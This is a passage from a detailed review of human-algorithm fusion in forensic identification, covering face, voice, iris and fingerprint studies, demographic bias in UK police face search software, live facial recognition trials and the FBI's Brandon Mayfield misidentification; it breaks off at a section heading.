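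A median AUC of 1.0 on 20 pairs is close to what one would expect even if the combined judgements still contain errors. With 12 mated and eight non-mated pairs, the AUC depends on only 96 combinations of one mated and one non-mated pair. The best algorithm alone ranked 92 of these correctly. If it shared no errors with a median examiner, the formula gives an AUC of about 0.988 for their average, which means roughly one combination in the wrong order.

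Averaging several people's judgements also helped. The median reached 1.0 with four examiners or three super-recognisers. Ten students together reached only 0.88, below the median for one examiner. Fusion also reduced people's high-confidence errors, and adding the best algorithm reduced them more than adding a second person did.

The choice of pairs may have favoured combining human and algorithm judgements. Eight of the 20 pairs came from a set on which algorithms from 2006 had failed completely, and the researchers chose the other 12 partly because students often got them wrong. This selection could make the errors of people and algorithms less alike than they are in casework, although the 2017 algorithms worked quite differently from those from 2006.

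### Choosing whom to pair with the algorithm

Group averages can hide people whose ratings make the algorithm's results worse. In 2025, Phillips and colleagues therefore asked whose ratings an organisation should combine with an algorithm's. They propose combining two judges' ratings only if the judges are similarly accurate alone, which they call the "proximal accuracy rule".

The researchers reanalysed two existing tests. In the first, 27 facial examiners, 32 students and 14 other people who had attended a facial identification meeting saw 84 pairs for 30 seconds each. The second was the 2018 test of 184 people. For each person, they calculated the fusion benefit, which is the AUC of the averaged human and algorithm judgements minus the AUC of whichever was more accurate alone. They then looked for the accuracy gap between person and algorithm beyond which using the algorithm's score alone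 was better.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 184 |
| Pairs | 84 | 20 |
| Year of the algorithm | 2015 | 2017 |
| Correlation of benefit with accuracy gap | −0.90 | −0.85 |
| Largest useful gap in AUC | 0.092 | 0.188 |
| AUC of the algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Mean AUC, everyone averaged with the algorithm | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Mean AUC, only people within the useful gap averaged | 0.969 | 0.975 |
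| Mean AUC, people in the best possible pairs | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Mean AUC, people in random pairs | 0.946 | 0.874 |

On the first test, adding the judgements of a person with an AUC of 0.855 could still improve the accuracy of an algorithm with an AUC of 0.947. But when the researchers averaged each person's judgements with the algorithm's, 18 of the 73 combinations (24.66%) did worse than the algorithm alone, and the worst had an AUC of 0.874. On the second test, the mean accuracy of these combinations was lower than the algorithm's own. Including people indiscriminately can therefore reduce accuracy, even though no one in these tests saw the algorithm's answer or could overrule it.

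The strong correlations for human-algorithm pairs mostly show that accurate people make better partners. The algorithm's AUC was the same in every combination and higher than most people's. For those people, a smaller gap therefore means only that the person was more accurate, and a larger benefit means only that the average was more accurate. The correlations for pairs of people, −0.74 and −0.70, are better evidence for the rule because both partners varied.

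The data also can't show what happens when a person is far more accurate than the algorithm. The highest possible AUC is 1, so nobody could beat the algorithm by more than 0.053 on the first test or 0.042 on the second, and both margins are well within the gaps at which combining judgements is useful.

Phillips and colleagues chose each cut-off to give the best average for a group of people and then reported the average for the same group. This probably inflates the average only slightly, because they had just one number to choose. The result for the best possible pairs of people is more doubtful, because the researchers picked those pairs from thousands of combinations whose results they already knew.

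In practice, an organisation would have to measure a person's accuracy on one test and then apply the cut-off to new cases. By a standard approximation, the standard error of an AUC near the cut-off is about 0.04 on the 84-pair test and 0.1 on the 20-pair test. Each error is roughly half the useful gap for that test, so many people would fall on the wrong side of the cut-off by chance.

The cut-offs differ by a factor of two. If the bell-curve model holds, the first corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between the errors of people and the algorithm, and the second to one near zero. The useful gap therefore seems to depend on both accuracy and how similar the errors are. The images also matter, since the same 2015 neural network had an AUC of 0.947 on the first test but 0.68 on the 2018 pairs.

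An examiner would have less to add to a much better algorithm. If the algorithm's AUC were 0.9999 and the examiner's were 0.092 lower, at 0.908, their sensitivities would be 5.26 and 1.88. The examiner would have only 36% of the algorithm's sensitivity, so a plain average of their judgements would be less accurate than the algorithm alone, even if they shared no errors. The examiner would need an AUC of about 0.94 for averaging to help. An algorithm this good on ordinary photographs would do worse on pairs as hard as those in the 2018 test, so a laboratory would need to measure both the examiner and the algorithm on the images it receives.

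### How alike the errors of people and algorithms are

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes runs a proficiency test in face comparison every year. In the 2018 test, which had 20 pairs, the mean AUC was 0.91 for 16 facial examiners, 0.88 for 37 super-recognisers and 0.88 for 10 open-source algorithms. The researchers also compared how the participants ranked the pairs by similarity. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that two participants ranked the pairs in the same order.

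| Judges compared | 13 mated pairs | 7 non-mated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners and algorithms | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| Super-recognisers and algorithms | 0.26 | −0.22 |
| Examiners and super-recognisers | 0.25 | 0.37 |

On non-mated pairs, the algorithms tended to give lower scores to the faces that looked most alike to people. This favours fusion, and combinations of people and algorithms, with AUCs from 0.92 to 0.99, almost always beat combinations of only people or only algorithms. Averaging several algorithms helped little, probably because developers build them in similar ways and train them on similar photographs.

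The negative correlations are based on seven non-mated pairs, so one or two unusual pairs could explain them. Carragher and Hancock used 84 non-mated pairs and found that people and their algorithm tended to have trouble with the same ones. The published fusion results also feature algorithms that the researchers picked after seeing which worked best in combination, although the researchers report that nearly all the algorithms gave similar results.

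Examiners and super-recognisers also used the rating scale differently, which would affect any average of their ratings. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were high-confidence "same person" answers, while examiners made no such errors. If a super-recogniser wrongly gives a non-mated pair +5 and an examiner cautiously gives it −2, the average is +1.5, which favours "same person".

Combining human judgements with those of newer algorithms may not improve accuracy on a small test. In *A forensic facial examiner and professional team advantage for masked face identification*, Noyes, Moreton and colleagues (2025) tested 61 facial examiners, 39 professional teams and six algorithms on 20 pairs in which one face wore a real mask. The median AUC was 0.88 for examiners and 0.95 for teams. Three older algorithms had AUCs of 0.88, 0.96 and 0.97. The three newest ranked every pair correctly,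 so averaging their scores with people's ratings could not have improved accuracy and might have introduced errors.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to people because the researchers chose the pairs that volunteers found hardest in a pilot study and did not look for pairs that were hard for algorithms. Noyes and colleagues did not test fusion. They point out that nobody has settled how to combine an algorithm's score with an examiner's conclusion in a single case, partly because algorithms have no equivalent of "inconclusive". One proposal is to convert the score into a likelihood ratio, but current face recognition systems are not designed to support forensic work in this way.

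### Asking people only about doubtful pairs

Averaging requires a person to judge every pair. *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (2023) describes a method that needs fewer human judgements because it uses them only where the algorithm's confidence is low. In most of its surveys, people were more accurate than a group of algorithms on the pairs where the algorithms' confidence was lowest.

The benefit depended on how accurate the algorithm was. On one set of about 6,000 pairs, an algorithm alone was right 73.5% of the time. Replacing 1,871 of its decisions with human ones raised accuracy to 75.9%, a net gain of about 141 right answers, or one for every 13 human decisions. With a more accurate algorithm on the same images, 778 human decisions produced a net gain of about four right answers.

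This method keeps a weak judge from worsening scores that are clearly right, but it can't correct an error that the algorithm makes with high certainty, such as a very high score for two strangers who look alike.

### Voices

*Human Assisted Speaker Recognition (HASR) in NIST SRE10* (Greenberg, Martin and colleagues, 2010) describes the first of NIST's tests in which people and software could work together to compare voices. Participants decided whether an interview recording and a telephone recording had the same speaker. They could use listening alone or combine it with software in any way, and they had to submit each answer before receiving the next pair.

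*Including human expertise in speaker recognition systems* (Greenberg, Martin and colleagues, 2011) reports on 20 entries from 15 organisations, tested on 15 difficult pairs of recordings. The entries missed 38% of the same-speaker pairs and wrongly accepted nearly half of the different-speaker pairs. One entry answered "same speaker" every time. Eight entries also covered another 135 pairs, on which they missed about 35% of the same-speaker pairs and wrongly accepted about 41% of the different-speaker pairs. Greenberg and colleagues conclude that the entries did not appear to do as well as the best fully automatic systems on these recordings.

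The organisers used an automatic system to find difficult recordings, which should have put software at a disadvantage. For the first 15 pairs they also listened to the candidates and picked the most confusing ones, but for the different-speaker pairs in the larger set they chose recordings at random after the software had identified similar voices. The selection therefore doesn't easily explain the weak results of the human-assisted entries. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of combining human and software judgements, because each team had its own method and some may not have used software in their decisions.

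One team later extended its part of the test to more listeners, as reported in *Speaker verification by inexperienced and experienced listeners vs. speaker verification system*. When the two speakers were different, between 3% and 90% of listeners correctly said so, depending on the pair. Experienced listeners did not do significantly better than inexperienced ones. The listeners' decisions and the software's were partly complementary, so combining them with a suitable formula might have improved the results.

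In NIST's 2012 round, a team from Brno took a plain average of listeners' scores and those of one automatic system (Matějka, Glembek and colleagues, 2013, *BUT HASR'12 Experience*). The ten listeners, who had no forensic training, scored up to 20 pairs from −5 to +5. The submitted answers were right on 14 of the 20 pairs. The automatic system alone was right on 14 with recordings the team had edited by hand, and on 15 with the originals.

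The automatic system had no more weight in the average than any one listener, although the system was more accurate than most of them. The judgements also weren't independent, because listeners could see the system's score and at least two based their decisions mainly on it. Listeners also knew that NIST had chosen pairs on which automatic systems made errors, which encouraged some to reverse the system's answer.

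One of those two, a speaker recognition researcher, was right on 16 of 18 pairs. This listener knew how poor recordings affect such systems, and so distrusted low scores when the two recordings differed greatly in quality. That is a sensible way to use an algorithm, but the listener's result could be due to chance. Someone who is right 70% of the time would do this well in about 6% of such tests, and ten listeners took part. Matějka and colleagues warn that the results are not statistically significant.

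### Fingerprints and irises

Fingerprint research on fusion has mostly looked at combining people's judgements. Tangen, Kent and Searston (2020), in *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*, pooled the independent judgements of professional analysts and compared the groups with individuals. No comparable test seems to have averaged examiners' conclusions with AFIS scores. In such a test, the search would already have used the scores to select the candidates. The remaining scores would all be fairly high, so they might separate mated from non-mated pairs less well than scores for randomly chosen prints would.

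Iris comparison shows more clearly that people and software fail on different material. In *Performance of Humans in Iris Recognition* (2018), people judged pairs of iris images that included diseased eyes and eyes photographed after death. Overall, they were right nearly 70% of the time, compared with 89% for the best of three programs. But people did much better than all three programs on diseased eyes, where the programs tended to reject pairs that came from the same eye.

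Part of that advantage may come from the programs' thresholds. None of the three programs accepted any non-mated pairs, while people wrongly accepted about a quarter of them. With a looser threshold, the programs would have accepted more of the diseased mated pairs, perhaps while wrongly accepting few non-mated ones. Because the comparison used one fixed threshold, it can't show whether people were better at telling diseased irises apart or just more willing to answer "same".

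According to *When Humans Judge Irises* (2026), an earlier study by Guest and Stevenage found that people performed about as well as automatic systems and that combining their decisions with the software's output reduced false acceptances. Fewer false acceptances alone don't show that the combination is better at telling matches from non-matches, because a system that accepts a pair only when both the person and the software do will usually make fewer false acceptances but more misses.

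The same paper describes research in which people noticed a resemblance between a person's left and right irises, and between the irises of identical twins. The software scored these pairs like pairs from unrelated people. People and software were clearly responding to different features, but the human impression isn't necessarily useful for identification, because it could lead someone to mistake one twin for the other.

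A plain average of human and algorithm judgements is unlikely to improve on the best current iris software. *Lowering the Barrier to IREX Participation* (2026) reports sensitivities of about 4.9 to 5.9 for the best programs on one set of images. The people in the 2018 study had a sensitivity of roughly 0.9, calculated from their overall rates of correct answers. Averaging their judgements with those of a program at 5 would give a sensitivity of about 4.2, even if the two shared no errors. The studies used different images, so this is only a rough comparison. The programs' sensitivities also leave out comparisons for which a program failed to produce a usable score, where an examiner might contribute more.

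## Error rates across demographic groups in people, algorithms and teams

A person and an algorithm working together can be more accurate than either alone and still make most of their errors on one group of people. People compare faces from their own racial group more accurately than faces from other groups, and many algorithms falsely match women, Black people and Asian people more often than White men. Whether a reviewer offsets an algorithm's bias depends on how well that reviewer catches the algorithm's false matches in each group.

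### How review can change a disparity

Suppose an algorithm runs 10,000 database searches for people from group A and 10,000 for people from group B, none of whom are in the database. It returns 400 false matches for group A and 100 for group B, a disparity of 4 to 1. The table shows how three hypothetical reviewers would affect that disparity.

| Effect of the reviewer | Share accepted, A | Share accepted, B | Errors left, A | Errors left, B | Ratio |
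|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the disparity | 5% | 20% | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1 |
| Passes it on | 10% | 10% | 40 | 10 | 4 to 1 |
| Enlarges it | 15% | 10% | 60 | 10 | 6 to 1 |

The ratio after review is the algorithm's ratio multiplied by the ratio of the shares of false matches that the reviewer accepts from each group. A reviewer who is equally good at rejecting false matches from both groups therefore leaves the disparity unchanged. To remove it, the reviewer would have to accept false matches from group A only a quarter as often as those from group B.

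Even the reviewer in the last row reduces the difference between the groups from 300 errors to 50. A police force that reports the difference and a critic who reports the ratio could both be right about the same data.

Review can also make miss rates differ between groups. If the algorithm finds 99% of true matches in both groups, but the reviewer accepts only 70% of those from group A and 80% of those from group B, the team misses about 31% of true matches in group A and 21% in group B.

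### The other-race effect in people

People are less accurate with faces from other racial groups, which psychologists call the other-race effect. *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined results from 39 articles with nearly 5,000 participants. People were about 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face they had seen before if it was from their own racial group. They were about 1.6 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen if it was from another group. Since people made more errors of both kinds with faces from other groups, the effect is at least partly a reduced ability to tell seen faces from new ones.

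Those were memory tests, whereas a reviewer has both photographs on the screen. Megreya, White and Burton (2011), in *The other-race effect does not rely on memory*, showed British and Egyptian participants the faces together and still found the effect. The figure of 1.6 is only a rough guide to the size of the effect in side-by-side comparison. In the example, the reviewer who enlarges the disparity has a ratio of 1.5.

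The effect on a whole organisation depends on the demographic mix of its reviewers. Suppose every reviewer accepts 10% of false matches from their own group and 15% of those from the other group. If 90% of the reviewers belong to group B, they accept 14.5% of the false matches from group A and 10.5% of those from group B. If half belong to each group, they accept 12.5% of both. A balanced workforce would not add to the disparity between groups, but the algorithm's 4 to 1 ratio would remain.

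### How algorithms' errors differ between groups

An algorithm's false match rate and its miss rate, also called the false non-match rate, need not differ between groups in the same way.

The best-known evidence is a 2019 report by NIST, which tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from US government databases. In one-to-one comparisons, false match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for White faces, depending on the algorithm. False match rates were also higher for women, children and elderly people. Miss rates varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

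Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such large gap between Asian and White faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs affects the gap. In searches, the algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate. Only the mugshots had race labels, so for the other images NIST used country of birth as a proxy for race and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

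NIST has continued to test newer algorithms. A table on its *FRTE Demographics* page, last updated in March 2025, summarises how both error rates vary by age, sex and race. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec's false match rate for its worst group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 algorithm to 0.5% for one submitted in 2024. The newer rate still means one false match in every 200 comparisons.

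### The 2025 test of the UK police database

British police use Cognitec software to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the version in use, FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5 (released in 2020), for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

The laboratory used good-quality photographs of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from a police youth organisation. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained another photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked that photograph first in all but three of them, so it was almost equally good at finding people from every group.

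Another 3,914 searches were for volunteers who were not in the database. The table gives the percentage of these searches that returned at least one false match at four thresholds. It also gives the percentage of people in the database whom the software missed at a fifth threshold, 0.90, which produced no false matches.

| Person searched for | False, 0.70 | False, 0.75 | False, 0.80 | False, 0.85 | Missed, 0.90 |
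|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 9.9 |
| Black men | 26.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| Asian women | 48.0 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Asian men | 38.6 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| White women | 14.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| White men | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.5 |

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women at certain settings. That ratio comes from the 0.80 threshold and is very imprecise. The average rate for all 168 White volunteers was 0.04%, with a standard error of the same size, as would happen if only one of them had any false matches. The ratio is 12 to 1 at 0.75 and about 5 to 1 at 0.70. The disparity is not in doubt, and in percentage points it grows as the threshold falls.

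Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then missed 13.1% of Black volunteers, 8.7% of White volunteers and 2.1% of Asian volunteers.

The results for Asian volunteers look mostly like a difference in criterion. Their scores were generally higher, so at the same threshold they had more false matches and fewer misses than White volunteers. At 0.85, the software found 99.2% of Asian volunteers and made false matches in 0.2% of searches, close to its results for White volunteers at 0.80 (98.7% and 0.04%). The software seems to have been less able to tell Black people apart, and a different threshold would not close that gap. At 0.85, it found 96.8% of Black volunteers and made false matches in 0.6% of searches, both worse than the figures for White volunteers at 0.80.

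Volunteers aged 42 and over, the laboratory's oldest group, had the fewest false matches, although NIST had found high false match rates among the elderly. The group included middle-aged as well as elderly people, and only about a quarter of the custody photographs showed people aged 40 or over, so these volunteers had fewer potential look-alikes of their own age.

These rates are for the person police are looking for, but a false match harms someone else in the database. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would appear as the top false match if police searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. The table gives its results at a threshold of 0.70, with the share of searches calculated from the arrest numbers.

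| Group | Share of searches | Share of top false matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women's share of the false matches is thus about nine times their share of the searches. The imbalance is probably smaller on the real database, because it presumably contains many more White men, and so more White look-alikes, whereas the test database had equal numbers from each group. The real database is also about 100 times as large, so false matches at the same threshold would be more common for everyone.

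### The vendor's reply and the government's response

Cognitec's marketing manager, Elke Oberg, told Biometric Update that several upgrades since version 5.5 had made the software, then at version 5.9, more accurate and much less biased. This is a reasonable defence of Cognitec's newer products, but the police were still using the old version.

The police have not published their threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that at the operational setting, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, that rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85. The operational threshold is therefore probably 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. The Home Office nevertheless says the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups only "in a limited set of circumstances".

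Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. According to documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, they learned of it in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had reduced the share of searches that returned possible matches from 56% to 14%.

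That fall does not show how many useful leads the police lost. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of the true matches among the volunteers' photographs. Either most of the candidates that disappeared from police searches were the wrong people, or images from real cases score much lower than the volunteers' photographs did. If the second explanation is right, the test is a poor guide to error rates in casework. Police could check which explanation is right by counting how many of the lost candidates turned out to be the right person, but no such count seems to be public.

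The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, was disappointed that nobody had told it about the problem earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The Home Office responded to the test by asking the police inspectorate to examine face searches and buying a new algorithm from IDEMIA, while the police reissued their guidance on checking results. By 13 November 2026, the inspectorate had issued a warning about police use of the technology, according to iGuRu.gr's *Αναγνώριση προσώπου στη Βρετανία* (2026).

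The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the replacement on the same photographs. The algorithm made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on IDEMIA's scale. Outside that range, error rates differed between groups. At a much stricter threshold, where it missed 5% of people overall, it missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men. At a looser threshold, where 5% of searches for people not in the database produced a false match, only the differences between age groups were statistically significant.

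The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) said that the new algorithm was "without bias" and that forces could start using it in 2027. It also promised a law requiring independent bias tests and a watchdog that could seek court orders against forces that broke the rules.

The claim "without bias" is stronger than the test supports. The test produced no false matches in 3,914 searches, but if the searches were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,300. In a database 100 times as large, that could become about 8%, and the test can't show how such errors would divide between groups. The police could also choose a threshold outside the range in which the algorithm treated every group equally. A chief constable sets one threshold for all forces, and the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds, according to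 *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026).

The Home Office's main reassurance about the old software is that a trained user and an investigating officer look at every possible match. However, the National Physical Laboratory tested only the software and explicitly did not assess whether the people who review its results correct any bias.

### Why reviewers may share the algorithm's errors

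A reviewer can easily reject a false match that pairs a man with a woman, or a Black person with a White person, but face recognition algorithms seldom produce such matches. In *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020), Howard, Sirotin and colleagues tested five commercial algorithms on 333 volunteers. All five gave higher scores to pairs of different people when the two shared a gender and race. An iris algorithm they used as a control did not. In the UK test too, most false candidates were from the same demographic group as the person in the probe.

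This pattern raises scores within every group, so it does not by itself put any group at a disadvantage. But it means reviewers mostly see the false matches that people find hard to detect. When the reviewer belongs to a different racial group from the people pictured, the other-race effect applies to both faces.

Howard and colleagues also found that the pattern might be avoidable. Features linked to race and gender explained only about a tenth of the variation in scores, and removing them mathematically only modestly reduced the separation between the scores of mated and non-mated pairs. An algorithm built to ignore race and gender might therefore make more of the obvious errors that reviewers can easily catch.

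*Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) found that ordinary people and academic models were both less accurate on women and on people with darker skin, by similar amounts. People's gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' own demographics, so the other-race effect was not the only cause. The similarity makes it less likely that people would correct a model's bias, but it doesn't show that they would repeat its particular errors, because a person and a model with equally large gaps between groups can still misjudge different pairs of faces.

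Reviewers may also offset some of the bias. If an algorithm gives one group higher scores, a fixed threshold acts like a looser one for that group and lets through pairs that look less alike, which are easier to reject. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest score interval and 21% in the strictest, where the false match rates were 100 times lower. If two groups differed in the same way, review would reduce a disparity of 100 to 1 to about 40 to 1. The other-race effect could cancel part of that reduction when most reviewers belong to the group with fewer false matches.

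White and colleagues' participants did slightly better on passport lists for non-Caucasian applicants, despite the other-race effect. But the study did not compare each demographic group's errors before and after human review, so it can't show how review affected the algorithm's disparity between groups.

### Multiracial teams and averaged judgements

If reviewers from different groups have opposite biases, combining their answers might balance out their biases. Suppose again that each reviewer accepts 10% of false matches from their own group and 15% from the other, and that a match counts only if two reviewers independently accept it. Two reviewers from group B would let through 2.25% of the false matches from group A and 1% of those from group B. One reviewer from each group would let through 1.5% of the false matches from either group, which makes the rates equal but raises group B's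 from 1%.

In *Collaboration to improve cross-race face identification*, Cavazos, Jeckeln and O'Toole (2023) had East Asian and White participants identify faces from both groups, alone and in pairs. Working together improved accuracy for both own-group and other-group faces. Pairs who made their decisions together did no better than a computer's combination of their separate answers, so an organisation could get the benefit without bringing the two reviewers together. The study did not test teams that included an algorithm. Accuracy can also improve for both groups of faces without the gap between them narrowing.

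A person's bias and an algorithm's bias would cancel out only if they were opposite. Suppose non-mated pairs from group A look more alike than those from group B, by half a standard deviation, to both the person and the algorithm. If each uses a threshold that falsely matches 5% of group B's pairs, each falsely matches 12.6% of group A's. Averaging their judgements reduces the random variation but not the bias they share. If their errors are otherwise unrelated and the threshold for the average is set to falsely match 5% of group B's pairs, the average falsely matches 17.4% of group A's. It would also find more of the mated pairs in both groups, so overall accuracy would improve while the disparity grew. If group A's non-mated pairs instead looked half a standard deviation less alike to the person, the biases would cancel out and the false match rate would be 5% for both groups.

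When an algorithm is very accurate, the person reviewing its answers may be the only source of disparity. Jeckeln and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification*, gave 54 Black and 51 White participants pairs of Black faces and pairs of White faces chosen to be difficult. The participants made many errors, while two leading algorithms made none for either race. A reviewer could not have improved the algorithms' results on those pairs, but could have made them less equal by overruling more correct answers for one race than for the other.

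These participants were members of the public, but examiners' training might reduce the other-race effect. Jeckeln and colleagues have since designed tests for professionals too, in *Designing cross-race tests for forensic facial examiners, super-recognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2024).

### Aided decisions by demographic group

No published experiment seems to measure an algorithm's errors for each demographic group and then the errors that remain after people see its answers. Some experiments with accurate aids used faces from several ethnic groups, but their main results combine the groups. In Stewart and Kukucka's mock searches, all the faces with scores were White, so the searches can't show whether a score has more influence when the faces are Black.

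Researchers have observed group differences in people alone and in algorithms alone, but they can still only infer whether human review removes, preserves or enlarges an algorithm's disparity. Complete removal seems the least likely, because reviewers would have to be much better at rejecting false matches from the group that the algorithm confuses most. The evidence does not favour either of the other two outcomes. The other-race effect and faces that are difficult for both people and algorithms would increase the ratio of error rates between groups. However, if an algorithm gives one group higher similarity scores, the look-alikes it passes to reviewers from that group would be easier to reject, which would reduce the ratio.

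An experiment could measure the result directly by having reviewers from several racial groups judge an algorithm's actual false matches and true matches for each group, while other reviewers judge the same pairs without seeing its answers. The algorithm's own error rates would show the initial disparity, and the unaided reviewers' error rates would show how much people add without its influence. UK police could run a simpler version, since their users already accept or reject possible matches from about 25,000 searches a month. They would need to record each decision with the candidate's demographic group, and later find out which candidates were the right people.

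## Observed use and documented misidentifications

In most of the experiments, people knew they were in a study and their mistakes harmed nobody, unlike in police work. Researchers have watched operators check alerts from live face recognition systems, and investigators, journalists and lawyers have reconstructed several wrongful arrests that followed a database search.

### Live face recognition in London and South Wales

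Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If a face scores above the threshold, the system sends an alert, and an operator compares the two images and decides whether officers should stop the person. Fussey, Davies and Innes (2021), in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, watched operators do this for more than 85 hours, at six deployments by London's Metropolitan Police and seven by South Wales Police. Both forces were running trials of NEC's software. South Wales Police paid for the Welsh part of the research.

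In London, the researchers recorded each alert, whether the operators found it credible, and whether an identity check in the street confirmed it.

| Two deployments at each place | Alerts | Judged credible | Proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June and July 2018 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho, December 2018 | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| Romford, January and February 2019 | 24 | 16 | 7 |
| Total | 43 | 27 | 9 |

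The published totals differ slightly. The same paper's text gives 26 credible alerts out of 42. Good Morning America's *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police* reports that Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, were certain of only eight correct matches out of 42.

Operators judged 63% of the alerts credible, and a third of those proved correct. The other 18 were unconfirmed, but some may have been correct, because officers sometimes lost the person in the crowd. Nobody checked the 16 alerts that the operators rejected. If every unconfirmed alert was false, the operators accepted 18 of 34 false alerts, or 53%. In Edakoth and colleagues' study, untrained volunteers accepted only 21% of false matches, even in the strictest score interval.

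But the volunteers had to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, while the operators had to decide whether to stop somebody. Stopping someone can make sense if there is a one in three chance that they are wanted for a serious violent offence, although the person stopped bears the consequences of a mistake.

Fussey and colleagues describe operators' tendency to defer to the algorithm. The acceptance rate can't establish this, because no other operators judged the same faces without an alert, but the researchers' observations are better evidence. At a briefing in London, one officer called the system "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. When two London operators disagreed about an alert, they always decided to stop the person, although operators in South Wales did not. In several London cases, a high similarity score tipped the decision towards a stop. Trainers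 in South Wales told operators to ignore the scores, but operators still read high ones aloud and seemed to be swayed by them. Scores had no such effect on people's choices in Stewart and Kukucka's mock searches.

Operators sometimes had only seconds to decide. During one alert in Leicester Square, the radio and the mobile tablets failed, so the officer checking the images himself ran after the person. The watchlist photograph showed moles missing from the camera image, and the eyes were a different colour.

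Operators in South Wales rejected far more alerts. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, they found 78 of the system's 2,632 alerts (3%) credible, compared with 80 of 268 (30%) at the other deployments. The police had loaded many poor photographs into the watchlist for the final, which produced a stream of low-scoring false alerts that bored and frustrated operators. One operator who saw few correct alerts came to trust the system less.

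Something similar may have happened in London, where operators accepted all five of the first alerts and 22 of the next 38. This is weak evidence, because at the later rate five acceptances in a row would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Fussey and colleagues also suggest that after hours in which nothing happens, operators welcome a rare alert as an excuse to act. Nobody has tested that idea, but it would help explain why London's operators accepted so many of the few alerts they saw.

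### The search that led to Brandon Mayfield

The fullest record of an examiner's error after a database search is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Investigators interviewed about 70 people and read thousands of pages of documents.

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI through Interpol. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked features on the print and searched three files in an AFIS that held the prints of more than 47 million people. Each search returned up to 20 candidates with scores.

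Green found no match among the candidates from the civil file or the file of suspected terrorists. In the criminal file, the fourth-highest score belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose prints were there because of an arrest in his teens. The list showed no names. Green decided that this candidate had left the print and, as was normal in his laboratory, did not compare the remaining candidates from that file.

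While Green was still working, he had asked his unit chief, Michael Wieners, to look at the two prints on the screen, and Wieners had said the comparison looked good. Wieners then asked John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, to verify the identification. Massey knew that a colleague had already made the identification. He agreed with it on 19 March, and so did Wieners, who had not done a complete examination himself. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences. One thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing.

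### How the examiners reinterpreted the print

Ten minutiae in the latent print lined up well with both Mayfield's finger and that of Ouhnane Daoud, the Algerian man who had left the print. The points were similar in position, ridge direction and the number of ridges between them. In several places, however, a ridge that ended in one man's print split in two in the other's.

After the examiners found these ten points, Mayfield's print led them to see others in the latent that were not there. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General calls this circular reasoning. Its report shows the features Green coded for the search alongside the revised interpretation from after he compared the latent with Mayfield's print. Experiments by Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues also suggest that a comparison print can change what examiners see in a latent, but here investigators could trace the change in a real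 case.

The examiners counted at least 15 matching points, more than the 12 that some countries require. They also relied on pores and other tiny details, none of which corresponded to Daoud's prints. The whole upper left part of the latent did not fit Mayfield's finger. Wieners told investigators that this area had worried him from the start, but he accepted Green's explanation that it came from a separate touch. But the ridges flowed consistently across the gap and the pressure was the same on both sides, which suggested a single touch.

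### The Spanish objection

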